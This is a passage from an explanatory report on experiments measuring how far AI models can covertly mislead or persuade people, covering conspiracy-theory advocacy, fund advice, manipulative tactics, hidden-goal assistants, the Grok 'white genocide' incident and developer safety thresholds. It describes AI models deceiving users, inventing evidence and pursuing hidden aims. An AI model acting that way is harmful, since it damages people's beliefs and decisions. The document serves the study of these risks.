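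Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation. A spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't binding. The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, called the experiment plainly unethical.

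Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Only figures from a draft remain, and other scientists can't properly check them. The study produced few benefits in the end, which weakens the argument that they outweighed the risks.

The moderators told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum's past discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. This method is safer for the forum's users, but it can't show whether the person who wrote the original post would have changed their mind.

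Consent still allows some realism. Yazan and colleagues' participants agreed to tracking and then searched however they liked, and the eight-week persuasion study shows that researchers can test covert influence on volunteers over a longer period. In a similar study of misleading advice, people could agree to use an assistant for two months, knowing that at some point it might give them bad advice on a minor matter. The researchers would correct the advice soon afterwards. On any given day, participants would probably be less guarded than someone who had read a warning ten minutes earlier.

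## How hard was the AI trying to mislead?

A misleading effect may be small because the model argued badly, partly refused the task or was given poor instructions, and not because people resisted. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had the least influence on health choices, compared with slanted cards. When it had only a covert goal, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in the health studies, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive in the health studies. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made the conversations less engaging. If so, the weak result partly reflects those safeguards, as well as how well people resist bad health advice.

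### Checking the adviser

A few checks help to tell the explanations apart.

| Reason for a small effect | What the researchers would probably find |
|---|---|
| The model lacked ability | It often gets the answer wrong when asked neutrally, or another model does better with the same instructions |
| The model refused | In the transcripts, it declines, stays vague or argues for the right option |
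| The instructions were poor | The same model has a larger effect with different instructions |
| People resisted | The model argued competently for the wrong option, and people still rejected it |

The chatbot in the fund experiment could find the better fund when asked neutrally, but this doesn't show that it was good at arguing for the wrong one.

Refusals can be hard to spot because a model may avoid a task without saying no. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared fifteen models on nine automated tests of persuasion. In one test, a model wrote paragraphs supporting false answers to factual questions, and a second model read each paragraph and answered the question. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Someone who counted only open refusals would have mistaken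 its low score for a lack of ability.

When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. It may have complied mainly when the false claim was easy to defend, which would inflate its score. The reader was also an AI, so these percentages don't measure how many people would believe the paragraphs.

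Researchers can read the transcripts themselves, but this takes a long time when there are thousands. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) used a separate AI model to judge whether a chatbot had tried to persuade.

Researchers can check the instructions by trying more than one version. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told some chatbots just to persuade people about a political issue and others to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best of eight in earlier research. But in their first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised agreement with its position by 17.1 percentage points with the simple instruction and only 12.7 with the information instruction. The other three models did slightly better with the information instruction, but chance could explain those differences. Every model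 complied in every conversation, so refusals weren't the cause. A team that had tested GPT-4.1 only with the information instruction would have underestimated its persuasiveness by about a quarter.

### Why counting tactics doesn't predict harm

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when its instructions asked for them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal and instructions not to deceive. The table shows how many people who started on the opposite side switched to the one Gemini or the cards promoted. (The percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios.)

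| Domain | Gemini asked to use tactics | Gemini given only a goal | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In policy, Gemini used tactics more than three times as often when asked to, but the difference in switching was small enough to be due to chance, as it was in finance. Asking for tactics made a difference in health and among people who already leaned towards the fund Gemini was promoting. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which made Gemini look weaker there, even though Gemini, when asked to use tactics, got a larger share of people to switch in health than in policy.

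Counts of tactics are a poor guide to harm, partly because a tactic can backfire, as when someone notices a guilt trip and stops listening. The eight tactics also don't include inventing evidence or leaving out an important fact, so the true but partial remark about management fees in the fund experiment probably wouldn't have counted as a tactic.

The count is also uncertain. The language model that identified the tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases.

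Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether individual tactics correlated with outcomes. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where Gemini maligned another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These correlations don't show what effect the tactics had, because Gemini chose them during the conversation. If it used guilt when someone kept disagreeing, guilt would be more common in conversations that didn't change people's minds, even if it helped a little. A better test would randomly assign the tactics, as studies with scripted messages can. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

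In simulated conversations, where a language model played the participant, tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the tested model's instructions asked for them, 22.3% when they gave only a goal, and 1.9% when the model was simply helping the user decide. Simulated participants differ from real ones, and half were instructed to resist. The tested model's instructions may also have raised the rates, since Akbulut and colleagues note that they could make them more aggressive with no real people involved. With both real and simulated participants, asking for tactics roughly tripled the rate compared with giving only a goal, so simulations may be useful for comparing instructions even though they overstate how often real people would encounter the tactics.

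### An experiment on arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and its instructions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to discuss the theory with an AI, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. They then rated their belief again.

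In the first two experiments, the researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. The first used a version without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth tested four newer models, which were also allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory. An evaluator based on the method of Kowal and colleagues judged whether the AI complied, and another AI system checked the claims against the web.

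| Model | Complied | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

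When GPT-4o argued against the theory, belief fell by 11 to 13 points in each of the first three experiments. So arguing for a theory was about as effective as arguing against it, unless the model had to be accurate. Large drops in belief were more common than large increases, though. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

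The accuracy instruction reduced the average rise in belief by about 7 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this largely to refusals, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. When GPT-4o refused to argue for a theory, it often argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it complied, belief rose by about 8 points. Roughly 4 points of the reduction therefore came from weaker arguments and 3 from refusals. This split is approximate because GPT-4o probably refused most often when a theory was hard to support with facts.

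Even with the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o increased belief in theories that were mostly false. It could do so by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Making more false claims didn't clearly make the newer models more persuasive either, since Claude made far fewer than Grok or Gemini and had at least as large an effect.

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. If the researchers had tested only this model and ignored the transcripts, they might have concluded that AI can't talk people into conspiracy theories. Averaging the four newer models would also have been misleading. The average is an increase in belief of about 12 points, much like standard GPT-4o's, even though one model moved people in the opposite direction.

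After people who had heard the case for a theory gave their second rating, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in another conversation with each person. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction came straight away and addressed the specific claims each person had heard, so the result doesn't show how well a general correction would work months later.

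These experiments measure belief rather than decisions, so they don't provide a misleading effect in percentage points of correct choices. Someone whose belief rises from 49 to 62 may not act any differently. The fourth experiment came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Claude, Grok and Gemini raised the share who would probably post in favour of the theory by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, so their beliefs can change more than their behaviour does.

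### What happens when newer models replace the ones tested

The main experiments on misleading advice used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment because new models came out soon after they started the first. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were collecting data, so their Gemini result combines two versions.

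Newer models may mislead more people because they argue better. The three newer models that mostly complied in the conspiracy experiments increased belief by 16 to 23 points, compared with 12 for standard GPT-4o. However, the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, and their participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the GPT-4o experiment.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wasn't significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. At most 421 people talked to each model when it was instructed to persuade, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points.

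Newer models may also mislead fewer people because they refuse more often, but this varies between developers. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request.

Refusals also depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories 97% of the time, and recommending a slightly worse fund is an even milder task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in six kinds of task. A model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another (the average correlation was 0.055). A new model's refusals on extreme topics are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave as a financial adviser.

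A new model can be better at misleading people than an older one and also refuse to do it more often. Suppose the old model always complies when told to mislead, and 30 more people in 100 choose wrongly than would without advice. When its successor complies, the figure is 45 in 100, but it complies only 40% of the time. If refusals don't affect people's choices, the successor misleads 18 in 100 overall. It is safer than the old model as released, but more dangerous if someone removes its safeguards.

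Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can measure a model's ability to mislead separately from its willingness by testing it before its final safety training. Outside researchers usually have only the released version, but they can report the results for all conversations alongside those in which the model complied, and repeat the experiment when a new version comes out.

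## What can the results say about AI in real use?

Suppose an adviser with a hidden objective lowers the share of correct choices by 30 percentage points in an experiment. Outside the experiment, the same adviser might cause thousands of bad decisions a year or hardly any. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers arranged for the adviser to mislead and for people to consult it. How strong the result is as evidence depends on the claim it is used to support.

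| Claim | Evidence needed | Can one experiment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can mislead people about this kind of decision | Random assignment and a sound benchmark | Yes |
| One model or interface misleads more people than another | Both tested on the same task, with enough people to detect a difference | Yes, for that task |
| Misleading advice is common | Records of what people ask and what systems recommend | No |
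| A model is safe | Small effects across the tasks, instructions and users that matter | No |

The fund experiment is enough to show that GPT-5 mini can mislead people choosing between two funds, but comparing models takes more people. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from four developers on political persuasion, with 19,145 participants, and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. A model's rank can change a lot from one task to another, so this is weak evidence about which model would persuade the most people to choose a bad fund.

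Researchers can show that a model can mislead people by finding one task in which it does. Showing that it can't is harder, because they would have to rule out an effect with every other task, set of instructions and type of user. It is also statistically difficult to show that a difference is close to zero. A null result is stronger evidence if the researchers gave the AI every advantage, since an adviser that fails to mislead people under easy conditions will probably fail under harder ones.

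### From a wrong choice to serious harm

The misleading effect measures only how often an AI's advice makes people choose wrongly, which is one of several conditions for serious harm. The AI also has to have a hidden aim and pursue it, and someone has to consult it about a decision that the aim concerns. A wrong choice then leads to serious harm only if nobody corrects it in time and the loss is large.

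In research on political persuasion, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between receiving a persuasive message and accepting it. An experiment that exposes every participant to the adviser measures only acceptance.

The table applies these steps to ten million users of an assistant. All the numbers are invented. The misleading effect is 30 points compared with no advice in both columns.

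| Step | An attacker tampers with a few accounts | The company gives every assistant a sales target |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has a hidden aim | 1 in 10,000: 1,000 people | Everyone: 10,000,000 people |
| The person consults it about a relevant decision | 10%: 100 | 10%: 1,000,000 |
| The advice makes the person choose wrongly | 30%: 30 | 30%: 300,000 |
| Nobody corrects the decision | 50%: 15 | 80%: 240,000 |
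| The loss is serious | 20%: 3 | 5%: 12,000 |

An experiment would give the same result for both advisers, but the company's sales target seriously harms 4,000 times as many people as the attacker does. Measuring the misleading effect more precisely would hardly help. If the effect were 20 points instead of 30, the attacker would harm 2 people and the company 8,000. If it were 40 points, the attacker would harm 4 and the company 16,000.

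Each percentage in the table applies only to the people left over from the row above, so filling the rows with averages from unrelated studies would be a mistake. For example, people probably check expensive decisions more carefully than cheap ones. If 40% of the company's potentially serious mistakes went uncorrected instead of 80%, the company would seriously harm 6,000 people rather than 12,000.

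Counting only serious losses also leaves out the small ones. If the 240,000 people with uncorrected mistakes lost an average of £20 each, they would lose £4.8 million in total. Akbulut and colleagues likewise argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

Some evidence about hidden aims comes from deployed systems. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla mention this case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and suggest that independent auditors could detect subtler attempts by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions change. Such an audit could catch a change that affects all users, but would probably miss one that affects only a few accounts.

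### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues tested what happens to a large persuasive effect when people use a chatbot more naturally. They built an assistant with web search and a mobile app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

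In one arm, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two arms used an ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of these two arms had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

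| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question opinion scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Predicting the covert campaign's effect from the open conversation would have given an answer wrong by a factor of about ten on the opinion scale. Part of the reason is that the assistant rarely found an opening to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the people it was supposed to persuade had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% never encountered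 it.

The published figures let us estimate how much this rarity mattered. Assignment to the covert arm raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who met the intended argument at least once. If the assignment affected opinions only through those conversations, the effect on the people it reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of about five must have other causes.

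The covert conversations probably had a weaker effect than the open one partly because they made the argument only in passing. They contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations. However, people ended up in this group through what they did during the experiment, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

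Even though this campaign was restrained, people in the covert arm were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. However, their actual use of the assistant and their trust in it didn't detectably fall.

Some features of the design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features may have made it harder. The assistant had instructions to avoid arousing suspicion, participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers didn't train the model to be more persuasive, which a determined company might do.

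### Why advice on a choice may be different

Dividing the fund experiment's 29-point effect by ten would be a mistake, because the political assistant had to wait for an opening, whereas someone who asks a chatbot which fund to buy has already provided one. The adviser can discuss that decision at length without seeming to change the subject. In this respect, the fund experiment is more like the open political conversation, although the fund adviser concealed its aim.

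People may also decide right after getting the advice. Someone who has bought a bad fund still owns it after the argument stops persuading them, whereas a political opinion can revert over the next few weeks without harm. However, a buyer with real savings at stake has more reason to seek a second opinion than someone answering a survey.

How often people ask for such advice still matters. Everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform that Velez and colleagues built. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have three or four about these topics in eight weeks, and very few of those would be about choosing a fund. A company promoting one product might have to wait a long time for most of its users to ask for relevant advice, but those who asked would want a recommendation.

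### Studies of pensions and savings

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues studied people making a kind of decision they already faced. The participants were 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who had workplace pensions in which members choose their own investments. Each person divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could then revise their own. A bonus depended on how the investments performed.

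Neither recommendation was meant to mislead. Two OpenAI models had received the same product information, and one had produced a more aggressive portfolio than the other. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of the two. They scored every final portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). People who had seen the aggressive recommendation averaged 0.37 higher, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

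The average doesn't show how widespread the influence was. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolio, and 95% of those (about 77% of all participants) moved towards the recommendation. Those who revised moved roughly halfway to it. A choice between two funds can't measure partial movement, because it counts each person as either misled or not. If people responded to bad pension advice in the same way, it could affect most of them but cost each one less than following it completely would. They might follow it further if they could question the AI, which these participants couldn't do because they saw only a fixed recommendation.

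Choi and colleagues also cite studies in real financial institutions. In a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026), savings bank customers received AI-based advice before a series of investment decisions. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that introducing automated advice in employee savings plans made investors pay more attention and trade more. Rossi and Utkus (2024) found that automated advice improved diversification and returns relative to risk. The last two studies show that automated advice can change what people do with their own savings. But the services were specialised and meant to help investors, so the results can't show how many customers would follow a general-purpose chatbot that was working against them.

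### What would make a developer act?

Google DeepMind uses experiments on manipulation when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Its safety framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if one could reasonably expect the change to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition gives no number for how many people must change their behaviour, or by how much. The company calls the level exploratory and acknowledges that its risk assessments often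 involve subjective analysis.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model reaches an alert threshold | The company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to update the threshold. |
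| The model reaches the critical level | Before releasing it outside the company, Google DeepMind adds safeguards and prepares a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree. |
| The company can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level | It takes precautions accordingly. |

The internal body can consider whether other companies' models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. A model that misleads many people might therefore be acceptable to release if competitors' models already do the same.

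Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro shows how the company applied the rules. In a study of 610 people, the model influenced beliefs and behaviour more than slanted cards did on most measures. The company concluded that the results weren't near the alert thresholds, but the report doesn't say what those thresholds are, so outside readers can't work out how much larger an effect would have triggered a response.

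The lack of a significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro is only partly reassuring, because small increases can add up over successive models. If each of five successive models misled 4 more people in 100 than the one before, every comparison with the previous model could be non-significant even though the total increase was 20 percentage points. Comparing each model with the same slanted cards would reveal the trend. It would also be closer to the framework's definition, which concerns harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

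Experiments with people can inform only part of the definition, because whether a change in behaviour would cause severe harm also depends on the other steps between advice and loss. Google DeepMind relies on judgement for some of these steps. It recommends only moderately strict security for models at the manipulation level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. In effect, it predicts that someone will correct many of the bad decisions. The study of Gemini 3 Pro didn't test this prediction.

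*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A numerical threshold would make it easier to hold the company to its rules. As a hypothetical example, the company could promise to act if a model's advice lowered the share of correct choices by at least 20 percentage points, compared with no advice, in any of three specified tasks. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer might be tempted to pick tasks on which its model did little harm. But outsiders could repeat the test and check whether the company had kept its promise.

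Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about fifteen pages on harmful manipulation, up from about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

### What European rules require

The EU's ban on manipulative AI and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the AI Act, both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues note. A large misleading effect in an experiment can support the argument that a system is likely to cause harm. But a regulator would also need to know whether people consult the system about important decisions, and what happens to them afterwards.

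Some of that evidence can come only from real use. A safety and security framework published by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The August 2025 version, which links to the Code's safety chapter, also covers monitoring after release and independent external assessors. Monitoring an AI financial adviser could include comparing its recommendations with the fees its operator earns, and checking whether customers who followed them later complained or switched products. Researchers could then estimate how often bad advice led to real losses without causing any themselves.
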